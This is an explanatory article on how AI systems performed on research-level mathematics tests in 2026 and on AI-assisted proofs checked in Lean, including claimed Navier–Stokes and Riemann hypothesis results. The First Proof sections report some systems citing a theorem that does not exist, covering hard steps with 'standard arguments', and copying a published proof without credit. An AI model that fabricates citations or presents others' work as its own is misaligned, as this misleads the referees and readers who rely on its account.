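Professional mathematicians wrote the questions for FrontierMath, a test from the research institute Epoch AI. Its hardest level, Tier 4, opened in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems. Each has a definite answer, such as a large whole number, which a program can compare with the model's. The best model at the time scored about 5%. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected set of 43 problems, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new set in September and later solved the only remaining problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

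The corrections can't explain much of this rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 answers had been wrong, a perfect solver would still have scored 58%, more than ten times the best model's score.

It is less clear what the final score measures. The program checks only the answer, so a model can get full credit for spotting a pattern in small cases and assuming that it continues. OpenAI also paid for much of FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems, so there is reason to treat its own model's score with some caution. Models also seem to do much worse when nobody knows the answer yet. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AIs 68 unsolved problems, with a budget of $300 per problem, and required a proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%).

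### Formalising known proofs

Another way to test a prover is to give it a theorem with a published proof and ask it to write the proof in Lean. Lean has a public leaderboard for this, called lean-eval. Its organisers want hard theorems that Mathlib's existing definitions can mostly express, and a program verifies every submission. The code only has to be correct, so a solution that no person could read or reuse counts as much as an elegant one.

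The organisers usually dropped a problem if Aristotle, a prover from the start-up Harmonic, could solve it with one query. They acknowledge that this handicaps Aristotle. Suppose two provers can each solve 60 of 100 candidate problems, but not the same 60. If the organisers remove every problem the first prover can solve, the first scores zero on the rest, while the second may still score well.

The largest formalisations are much bigger tasks than a leaderboard problem. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved which arrangement packs spheres most densely in eight dimensions, and she and four colleagues soon did the same for 24 dimensions. A group that included Viazovska later began to formalise the eight-dimensional proof in Lean. Gauss, a system from the start-up Math, Inc., finished that work in early 2026 and then formalised the 24-dimensional proof. People had already supplied the original argument,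 the formal definitions, a blueprint and part of the code for the eight-dimensional proof.

In the September 2026 formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, people again supplied the mathematics, and Claude's agents wrote the Lean at more than a million lines a day. People wrote the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture at about 25,000 lines per work-year. Comparing line counts favours a machine, which doesn't need to keep its code short, but even if 99% of Claude's lines were padding, it would have worked far faster than people do. The statement of the final theorem is also easy for a reader to check, because Fermat's claim (no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2) uses only basic arithmetic. A statement about sphere packing first has to define density, and a mistake in that definition would be harder to notice.

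### First Proof in February 2026

None of these tests shows how a machine would do on a question from a mathematician's current work. Some benchmarks come closer by taking their problems from new papers. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) names two, LemmaBench and arXivMath, which use recent papers to reduce the risk that a model has already been trained on the solutions. But the solutions are public once the papers appear, so a later model may have been trained on them.

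Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, avoided this by using results they had proved but not published. The 11 mathematicians posted ten questions from their own research, kept the answers encrypted, and gave everyone a week to try them. The questions were lemmas with proofs of at most five pages. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, compares them to problems one might give a talented graduate student.

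In the organisers' own trials, the best public models wrote confident proofs for all ten questions and got two right. A nearly identical proof of one of the two turned out to have been published already. A sketch of a proof for another question had been on the website of Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist in the group, but the models couldn't fill in its gaps. The models tested included Gemini 3 Deep Think, a later release in the same line as Google's Olympiad system. This is fairly direct evidence that a gold-medal score does little to predict performance on research problems, at least when the model gets a single attempt.

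The companies did better with non-public systems. OpenAI first thought six of its ten answers were probably correct. A month later, Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, reported that five appeared to hold up. Google DeepMind's Aletheia seemed to have solved six, although experts disagreed about one. Together, the two companies had at least partially solved as many as eight of the problems. Amateurs and academics built their own networks of public models and added only one problem to the organisers' two. Armstrong, Kempe and Munos, in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, thought they had solved two, subject to an audit. Their first lesson was that one prompt isn't enough.

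It is unclear how much of the companies' success was due to the models alone. The rules prohibited mathematical help from people, but nobody enforced them. OpenAI's models received feedback from human experts, and OpenAI says that for some problems people picked the best of a few attempts to submit. Choosing among several attempts raises the score, as repeated attempts with Lean do, but here people did the checking. Google said that nobody had intervened in Aletheia's work, but outsiders couldn't verify this. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Howlett that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

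### The June rules

For the second round, the organisers ran every system themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how they loaded each entrant's code onto a rented computer, gave it all ten problems at once, and collected the answers within 24 hours. Nobody could intervene during the run. The underlying models had to be public, and the organisers published the logs afterwards.

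Thirty specialists graded the answers, with three assigned to each problem and two or three reading each solution. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. Referees could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. An answer passed if it needed no more than minor revisions. A flaw was minor if the referee was so sure a competent specialist could fix it that they didn't need to see the correction.

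Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* welcomed the February round as a project without industry sponsorship. By June the organisers were accepting unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, although none of the money went to the editors who made the final decisions. The referees didn't know which system had written what, so it is hard to see how the donations could have affected their grades.

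OpenAI, with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, was the only big company to take part. The other three entrants were harnesses, programs that call a model many times, divide up the work and check the results. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, relied mainly on the same OpenAI model but could also call Gemini and Claude. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) built a second harness on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and a team at Princeton built one on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rule about public models excluded Aletheia and Anthropic's unreleased Mythos (Castelvecchi 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*), so the June scores probably understate what the best systems could do at the time.

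### The June results

ProofCouncil passed six of the ten problems, UCLA's harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed five each, and Princeton's harness passed one. Between them, the systems passed seven. In the press, Castelvecchi gives the best score as six, while Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, gives "six or seven" and explains that some answers were borderline. Abouzaid and colleagues' published editorial decisions add up to six. But ProofCouncil produced nothing for Problem 6 because of errors on OpenAI's servers, and both of the other systems built on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved that problem. The organisers thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would have solved it too. Princeton's team also reported faults that spoiled part of its run.

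In Problem 3, several people hold shares that add up to 1, and each independently turns up to a meeting with probability *p*. The task is to find the values of *p* for which there is always at least a probability *p* that those present hold a total share of *p* or more. This fails for *p* = 0.4 with three equal shareholders, because at least two of them have to turn up, and the probability of that is only 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352. ProofCouncil found counterexamples for every *p* between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2, and proved the claim for two infinite families of values, one of them apparently new. The referees passed its answer even though it missed what the human authors considered their main idea, a connection to a well-known conjecture that would have settled all sufficiently small values of *p*.

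Problem 5, on the long-run behaviour of a randomly disturbed equation, had taken a group of specialists four or five weeks to solve. ProofCouncil solved it with a different method and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees called its solution essentially flawless. None of the other three systems passed.

Other successes relied more on published work. Richard Schwartz had adapted Problem 2 from his own recent theorem on paper Möbius bands, changing it so that the theorem did not apply directly. He wrote beforehand that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own. Three systems solved it, all by following his proof. Two of them didn't cite his paper, even though one had copied some passages almost line by line. The systems did more than a search engine could, since they had to adapt the argument to a different kind of map, but none found the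 kind of new solution that Schwartz had in mind.

On Problem 4, in metric geometry, no system came close to a full proof. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the result in a few lines from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, the author of the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem. Referees often found that the systems proved routine steps in great detail, then justified the hard one only with a false citation or an appeal to "standard arguments". Lean would have caught these gaps immediately, but its library lacks much of the mathematics in these problems.

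### What the human comparison is worth

The test behind Castelvecchi's headline that humans outperformed AI guaranteed the humans ten out of ten, because the organisers accepted only problems that a mathematician had already solved. They also tried the problems on several weaker models in advance, and those models solved none of the final ten. This screening removed only two candidates, one of them because a model had immediately reduced it to a published result.

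No mathematician attempted the whole set. It covers fields as far apart as computability theory and von Neumann algebras, and probably no one person could have solved six of the problems in a day. But on a single problem, a specialist in the relevant field, given enough time, was more reliable than any of the systems.

The time people spent on a problem was a poor guide to whether the machines could solve it. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy put four or five months into the work behind Problem 6, and two systems solved it without a significant error. Guth estimated that Problem 4 had taken him about two weeks, spending a third of his working time on it. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems were not clearly harder than the others but tended to be further from anything in the literature. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang, who set Problem 8, had given a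 good AI system a 40–50% chance of completing the last and hardest step, but none of the four systems completed it.

### The October round

The third round allowed proofs of up to 12 pages, and its referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, an answer counted as correct at 0.5 or above, and a system that declined to answer got zero. A wrong answer could therefore score lower than no answer, which had not been true in June.

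ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten problems, and Astra alone solved seven. MerLean, another academic harness, solved four. Anthropic's Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, solved three and declined to answer five. Humanize, which used Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, solved none. Together, the systems solved all ten problems.

| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
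|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof allowed | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Public models without a harness | 2 | 5 (ChatGPT 5.5 Pro) | 7 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Best system that the organisers ran | 2 | 6 (ProofCouncil) | 9 (ProofCouncil) |
| Problems solved by any entrant | up to 8, some partially | 7 | 10 |

A press release from First Proof (2026) says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. This implies a June score of seven for ProofCouncil, perhaps because the organisers credited it with Problem 6.

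With only ten problems per round, a gain of two could easily be luck. If Astra's true success rate was 70% and its predecessor's was 50%, chance would typically move the difference between their scores by about two problems. The rise from two in February to seven in October is harder to attribute to luck, especially as the permitted length of the proofs had more than doubled. But length is only a rough guide to difficulty, and the mix of fields changed each round.

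Harnesses helped less consistently than ProofCouncil's score suggests. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra as one of MerLean's base models, yet MerLean solved three fewer problems than Astra did from a single prompt. ProofCouncil solved two more than Astra, but its run cost $1,888 against Astra's $36, so each extra solution cost about $926. Even after ProofCouncil spent $951 on Problem 4 in June, the referees rejected the result. Abouzaid told Howlett that he worries about a future in which research grants need large budgets for AI.

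Citations improved but remained a weakness. The referees found them adequate in four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. They were also often unhappy with the writing, and gave a third of ProofCouncil's answers a negative average score for exposition.

A poorly written proof takes a long time to check. In June, 30 specialists met for two days to grade 39 solutions, or about a day and a half of expert time per solution. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solutions cost about $12 each to produce.

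## Which open problems have AI systems solved, and how sure are the proofs?

A problem listed as open may already have been solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI's science work, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, which are questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues them, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site listed a problem as open if he personally didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had searched the literature and found solutions that were already published. Weil deleted the post.

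The literature search was useful because it found papers that a specialist had missed. But anyone who claims to have solved an open problem has to show that the proof is correct and that nobody had already published one. A proof assistant can help only with correctness, so people who know the field still have to check that the result is new.

Johannes Schmitt, a Swiss mathematician, reported in December 2025 that GPT-5 had solved an open problem without human help. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*, the solution used techniques from a different area of algebraic geometry instead of the usual methods. Schmitt's paper labelled every paragraph as human or AI-written and linked to the prompts and transcripts. The paper was still awaiting peer review at the time.

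### Unit distances, zeta zeros and prime gaps

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. The newsletter Understanding AI describes it as the first "somewhat famous" problem that a language model had resolved. The problem is to place a given number of points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Four points give four such pairs when placed at the corners of a unit square, and five when they form two unit equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that, even in the best arrangements, the number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points.

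In August OpenAI announced progress on ten research-level problems and supplied Lean certificates, according to a timeline from Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean. "Progress" could mean much less than a solution, but outsiders can use the certificates to check exactly what OpenAI proved.

In the same month, Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the line that contains all of them if the Riemann hypothesis is true, up from 41.6%. Anthropic says two of its mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined the work. Another employee, Eric Easley, worked with Claude on the Lean version of the proof, which passes comparator, a standard tool for checking that a submission proves the intended theorem.

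This was a large jump, but Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a proof. A single zero off the line would make the hypothesis false, and a result about the share of zeros on the line can't rule that out. Even a share of 100% wouldn't be enough, because the share could approach 100% while infinitely many zeros lie off the line. For example, only 1,000 of the first million whole numbers are perfect squares, and only a million of the first trillion, so the share of numbers that aren't squares approaches 100% even though there are infinitely many squares.

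In September GPT-6 Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, and Lean FRO's timeline again records a formalisation. A group of mathematicians had lowered the bound to 246 in 2014. The goal is still to prove the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes are exactly 2 apart, as 11 and 13 are.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves under pressure, internal friction and any outside force. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, asks whether a smooth flow that obeys the equations always stays smooth. If not, there could be a "blowup", in which the predicted speed grows without limit in finite time. No real fluid does that, so a blowup would show that the equations sometimes fail to describe fluids.

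Most mathematicians had studied the problem without the outside force because they assumed it made no difference. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* explains that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa saw a way to use the force. Their method, called forcing, applies a carefully designed force that drives the fluid towards a blowup. The force has to stay smooth, since an infinite push would trivially produce an infinite speed.

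Tristan Buckmaster of New York University took up this method with Alpöge about a year before the result, using Anthropic's models. On 15 August 2026 they proved a blowup for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without friction. Lean accepted the proof, but Buckmaster found the models' English explanation barely readable, and he and Alpöge began rewriting it step by step. Before they finished, an internal OpenAI model proved a blowup for the full Navier–Stokes equations. Buckmaster posted the Euler result late on 7 September, hours before OpenAI's announcement.

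Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard rumours of his work with Alpöge and then set its model to work on forcing. He asked whether the model had seen his private prompts to OpenAI's Codex, which he and Alpöge had used throughout. By his account, an OpenAI researcher answered no but wouldn't say whether the company had trained the model on user data. OpenAI didn't immediately respond to Scientific American, so this is only his side of the dispute. If he is right, the agents started with a very valuable hint about which part of the equations to attack. Either way, the basic strategy came from people, since Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had been working on forced blowups for several years.

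The result also may not solve the problem that mathematicians cared about. Clay's official description accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Two say that flows with no outside force always stay smooth. The other two say that a flow can blow up, and they allow a smooth outside force. OpenAI's result uses such a force, so it fits the official wording but leaves open whether a fluid can blow up without one. According to Scientific American, it isn't clear that the method could be extended to that case, because the force is essential to it.

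Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a further result in September, a blowup for a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker friction. They withheld the paper because Lean hadn't finished verifying the proof, according to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science. On 20 November they announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that Understanding AI describes as stronger than OpenAI's. The solution received little attention because Alpöge announced the Riemann proof on the same day.

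### OpenAI's October releases

On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, which mathematicians now call "The Drop". Understanding AI counts 706 significant results, and The Next Web (2026), in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, counts 722 manuscripts. Many of the results came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

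Human referees couldn't have checked the 722 manuscripts in this release quickly. The specialists in June's First Proof round spent about a day and a half on each solution. At that rate, one specialist would need more than four years of working days. For the manuscripts with Lean proofs, a computer can do most of the checking, and people only have to read the definitions and the final statement. The other manuscripts are best treated as claims until someone has checked them.

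Claims about three more problems followed on 26 October. One was the Kakeya conjecture, which is roughly that a set with a line segment pointing in every direction must have full dimension, even if it has no volume. Another was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that certain logic puzzles take exponentially long to solve in the worst case. The last was Yang–Mills, another Millennium problem. Solving it requires a rigorous version of the quantum theory that physicists use for the forces inside atomic nuclei, and a proof that the theory's lightest particle has positive mass.

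The Yang–Mills claim remains unchecked, so it doesn't belong with the results that have a public Lean proof. Even a Lean proof wouldn't settle it immediately, because reviewers would first have to agree on a formal definition of a quantum field theory. Such a definition leaves far more room for mistakes than a statement about where a function equals zero.

### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

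For large enough values of *s*, the zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …, and mathematicians extend it to almost all complex numbers (numbers with a real and an imaginary part). It can also be written as a product with one factor for each prime, so its zeros give information about the primes. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, compares the 78,498 primes below a million with the prediction of a formula due to Gauss, which is about 78,627, an error of 129. The Riemann hypothesis says that the relevant zeros all have real part 1/2. If so, the formula's error in counting primes up to *x* never grows much faster than the square root of *x*, which is 1,000 when *x* is a million.

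OpenAI's October release had already included a proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians knew that the relevant zeros have real parts between 0 and 1, but couldn't rule out zeros arbitrarily close to those edges. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros are at least some fixed distance from the edges. If none had a real part above 3/4, for example, the error in estimating the number of primes up to a trillion would be around a billion, compared with around a million under the full hypothesis (ignoring slower-growing factors). Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that he had never expected to see even the weaker version proved in his lifetime. Researchers who analyzed OpenAI's proof found many familiar ideas in it, but Keating's first impression was that the proof of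 the full hypothesis worked quite differently.

In a four-page note that Mowshowitz quotes at length, Alpöge dates the start of the project to an OpenAI announcement of 6 October about "Stepanov determinants". Sergei Stepanov found a simple way to prove an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. In outline, his method puts an upper limit on the number of points in a set by constructing a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at each point. For example, the polynomial (*x* − 2)³ has a triple zero at 2. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at every point in the set, the set has at most ten points.

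Differentiating can reveal repeated zeros. For example, (*x* − 2)³ and its first two derivatives are all zero at 2. But whole numbers have no derivatives, so Stepanov's argument doesn't carry over directly. Alpöge says that he had Claude combine two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, and then guided the work to a similar situation in the real problem. There he and Claude looked at chains of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift would stand in for one repetition of a zero.

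Claude then suggested a chain of about √*X* lifts for a weighted count of the primes up to *X*, or about 1,000 lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge says this line would astonish other mathematicians more than any other, and that there were tens of similar moments. According to Head Topics, which takes its dates from his note, the pieces came together on 15 November, and the next day the argument also covered the generalised Riemann hypothesis. That version concerns Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions that track primes in regular patterns, such as those ending in 3 or in 7.

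All of this is Alpöge's own account of work with his employer's model, published a day after Anthropic's stock market debut. But a company promoting its model would have little reason to exaggerate the human share of the work, so his claim to have steered it is fairly credible. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reprints a news report in which Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compares Alpöge and the model to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" and says Alpöge clearly played a central role.

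According to Playtech.ro's *Un matematician anunță că a rezolvat cu ajutorul AI o problemă veche*, Terence Tao pointed out that Alpöge had used an internal Anthropic model, so the public couldn't have repeated the work with an ordinary subscription.

### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge published the argument as 17,374,215 lines of Lean because the text version came to more than 250,000 pages. While the Lean and Mathlib communities were checking it, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of his own checks.

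Besides nanoda and con-leche, Sutherland ran a checker called lean4lean, which at first stopped on five files because they exceeded its limit on computing steps. It accepted them after he raised the limit. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that someone rebuilt the project on a machine with no network connection and got an identical proof file of 61.5 billion bytes. The independent checkers read that exported file instead of Alpöge's original code, so the match is good evidence that they checked the right proof.

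Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science. Two further runs of Lean's official kernel over the whole proof were still running on 22 November. This was a minor gap in the checking, because the same kernel had already accepted each file separately.

Using several checkers helps only if they don't share a flaw. Suppose each of three checkers had a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly accepting this proof. The chance of all three being wrong would be one in a billion if their mistakes were independent, but still one in a thousand if the mistakes all came from the same faulty rule. The formal proofs that con-leche and con-ron can't accept an incorrect proof are valuable because they address this risk.

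On the first day, before the certification, James Maynard put his confidence at "98 or 99 percent". His remaining doubt was less about Lean than about whether the code proved the right statement. After the certification, Daniel Litt called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct". The Clay Institute's prize requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two more years, and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the lack of an award doesn't indicate whether the proof is right.

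The original code may soon matter less. Datta reported on 29 November that one team had compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines and found it correct. If this is confirmed, more than 99% of the original was unnecessary, and the new version would be much shorter than the 500,000-line formalisation of the Kepler conjecture. A group of specialists could realistically read it.

### What a Lean check leaves open

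Maynard's worry was easier to settle for the Riemann hypothesis than it would be for most new results, because the formal statement already existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that put the zeta function, the Dirichlet L-functions and a statement of the hypothesis into Mathlib. Mathlib's definition is short:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
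  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if *s* is a complex number at which the zeta function equals zero, and *s* is not 1 or a negative even number, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The negative even numbers are known zeros, which the hypothesis has always excluded. The statement also excludes 1 because the zeta function is undefined there, but Lean gives every function a value everywhere.

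A mathematician can check these lines in a few minutes, but they depend on the definition of `riemannZeta`, which itself depends on other definitions. Loeffler and Stoll's project used the same theory to prove known results, including Dirichlet's theorem that there are infinitely many primes in patterns such as 3, 7, 11, 15, … A serious mistake in the definitions would probably have made some of those proofs fail. Sutherland also tested the statement by using Alpöge's theorem to derive claims known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

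People also wrote this definition before anyone had a proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have chosen its wording to make their task easier. Reviewers have to be more suspicious when an AI system writes both the statement and the proof.

Navier–Stokes is harder on both counts. A formal version has to define smooth flows, the allowed forces and what counts as a solution. A small change in these definitions, such as allowing a force that itself becomes infinite, could alter the problem completely. Even a perfect translation of Clay's wording would allow an outside force, because the official problem does. Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the problem mathematicians meant to pose.

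Lean also doesn't check the prose that accompanies the code. Suppose a paper claims a result for every whole number, while the Lean theorem covers only those above 10. The kernel would accept the theorem, and a reader who saw "verified in Lean" in the abstract could easily think the broader claim had been verified. The risk is greatest when a model writes the paper and the formal proof separately. Each could contain a valid argument for a slightly different result, so someone has to compare them line by line.

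The Riemann proof largely avoids this danger because there is no paper that the code could fail to match. Alpöge warned that some of the descriptions in his note might need correction, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reported. An error there wouldn't affect the theorem, but it could mislead anyone who builds on his summary of the argument, including the explanation of theta lifts above. Rubinstein has begun drafting an explanation for other mathematicians, which humans will need to check in a way they didn't need to check the code.

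### Masullo's unfinished proof

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced another possible proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome. Masullo had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. Brian Conrad, Masullo's former thesis adviser, had been studying the 940-page draft for months. Conrad said that the proof was credible, had no major gaps and took a completely different approach from Alpöge's.

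About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had pointed out problems they had found with the help of AI models. He said that Masullo would have to fix them before anyone could accept the result, and that the overall strategy might not work. Masullo had said the paper was "in no way in a state that is fit for submission". According to Datta, he released it only because of Alpöge's announcement.

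Masullo had avoided AI partly because he worried that a model might use his ideas without giving him credit. Buckmaster's complaint about OpenAI makes this worry easier to understand, whether or not the complaint is justified. But avoiding AI also left him with no machine to check his work, and a leading specialist who spent months reading it missed problems that others found within hours. For now Masullo's draft is an unproven strategy. If he can repair it, mathematicians will have a second and perhaps more readable proof of a theorem already verified in Lean.

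### How much did people contribute?

The table leaves out the claims of 26 October. A dash means that the amount is unknown.

| Result | Date in 2026 | System | Human contribution | Compute | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős unit distance conjecture | May | OpenAI model | — | — | Reported as resolved |
| Progress on ten research problems | August | OpenAI model | — | — | OpenAI supplied Lean certificates |
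| 67.2% of zeta zeros on the line | August | Unreleased Claude | Encouragement during the search; expert review afterwards | 31 million tokens | Lean version passes comparator |
| Euler blowup with forcing | September | Claude, with Codex | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method; direction by Buckmaster and Alpöge | — | Verified in Lean by its authors |
| Navier–Stokes blowup with forcing | September | Internal OpenAI model; GPT-6 Astra for the Lean version | The forcing method; staff passed ideas between groups of agents | About 130 billion tokens | OpenAI produced a Lean proof; fits Clay's wording, but the unforced case is separate |
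| Prime gaps of at most 186 | September | GPT-6 Astra | Astra "helped"; exact split unknown | — | Formalised in Lean |
| OpenAI's mass release | October | Unreleased OpenAI model | — | — | Many have Lean proofs; the rest may contain errors |
| Stronger Navier–Stokes result | November | — | Buckmaster and Alpöge | — | Announced |
| Riemann hypothesis, including Dirichlet L-functions | November | Internal Claude | Alpöge chose and steered the approach | About six weeks; tokens unknown | Certified by the Lean and Mathlib communities |

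The evidence for what humans and AI systems each contributed is much weaker than the evidence that the proofs are correct. Anyone with a computer can rerun a Lean check, but evidence of the human share comes mostly from participants' own accounts, and for Navier–Stokes those accounts conflict. Schmitt's labelled paragraphs and published transcripts would help, although a transcript can't show which ideas a mathematician rejected before typing a prompt.

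Anthropic's August project can be roughly compared with Alpöge's proof. In August Claude had only a non-mathematician's encouragement, whereas Alpöge, a number theorist, steered the later work for six weeks. He probably deserves a good part of the credit for the difference in results, but the later work also had more time, possibly a stronger model, and the benefit of OpenAI's October results. To separate his contribution from these other factors, Anthropic would have to give the same model the same six weeks and the same published work, without Alpöge.

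## What do mathematicians still do that these systems do not?

In 1859, Riemann posed the question that Alpöge and Claude answered, and other mathematicians had since worked out exactly what it means and why it matters. Most mathematical work doesn't start from such a well-prepared question. Mathematicians also have to explain results, decide what to study, create definitions and theories, and notice their own mistakes. If an AI system falls short at one of these tasks, it may lack the ability, or its developers may never have trained it for that task. People may also want to do some of the work themselves, however good the systems become.

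### Explaining why a theorem is true

"Basically, no one doubted that the Riemann hypothesis was true," James Maynard said in the news report that Off the Kuff reprints. Mathematicians wanted to know why it was true. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, a proof used to both convince and explain, because nobody could check it without following the reasoning. Lean can now check the reasoning for them, so mathematicians can be confident that the hypothesis is true without knowing why.

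Several mathematicians objected when Alpöge released only the code, and The Algorithmic Bridge collected their reactions. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that the object of mathematics is the question "why?" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all". Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal called the release "garbled" and thought Alpöge should have written an intelligible account first. Brian Conrad found it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it. Granville and Conrad were mostly criticising Alpöge's decision to publish, so their objections are little evidence of whether Claude could have explained the argument. But Maynard expected the proof to bring "great understanding" and thought it could eventually rank among the highest achievements in mathematics.

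The prose version of the proof, which Alpöge wouldn't post because it was unreadable "slop", is poor evidence about Claude's ability to explain mathematics. It is unclear how long the text really was or whether anyone had tried to make it readable. Alpöge had put it at 250,000 pages, but he later said on X that this number was a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. He finds large numbers very funny and had expected the pedantic wording of the main theorem to give the joke away. He also admitted that the Lean code was "full of garbage" and suggested that the argument might become much simpler.

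The code did become much shorter within a week. Volunteers first tried deleting whatever the final theorem didn't use. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that this could remove only about 8% of the code, and that the trimmed version never compiled. The final argument made up just 6.6% of the proof, and the rest built tools for it, including a lot of established mathematics that Lean's library lacked. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic produced the 76,000-line version by using Claude to rewrite everything. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirms that the short version proves the same five theorems and that six proof-checking kernels accept it. Sernau's team also wrote an edition for human readers, which has documentation and a clearer structure and is about four times as long.

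Accounts in ordinary mathematical language have started to appear too. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini, reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements but proves none of them outright. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes two longer versions, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, that also rely heavily on AI and that nobody independent has fully reviewed. Checking the code in Lean doesn't verify such texts. According to The Indian Express, one preprint argued that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes didn't correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper.

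*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) already outlines Alpöge and Claude's argument. The hard part is proving an upper limit on a weighted sum over the primes and their powers. A zero with real part greater than 1/2 would make the sum exceed this limit, so there can't be one, and the zeta function's symmetry then rules out zeros on the other side of the line. According to Root.cz, the proof obtains the limit by constructing objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. These two properties can conflict. For example, a positive whole number divisible by 2²⁰ has to be at least 1,048,576, so it can't be less than a million. This outline is far from the full explanation Radziwiłł wants, but people working with AI got this far in about ten days.

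An easier problem shows that AI systems can explain at least some mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how Ravi Vakil and his colleagues used a system built on Gemini to study ways of placing a sphere inside certain other spaces. They began with a simple case, and Vakil called the resulting proof "very elegant, correct, beautifully written". It revealed a structure that suggested how to prove the general case. The Riemann code may be hard to understand partly because the system wasn't trained to write clearly, since a proof checker doesn't reward clarity.

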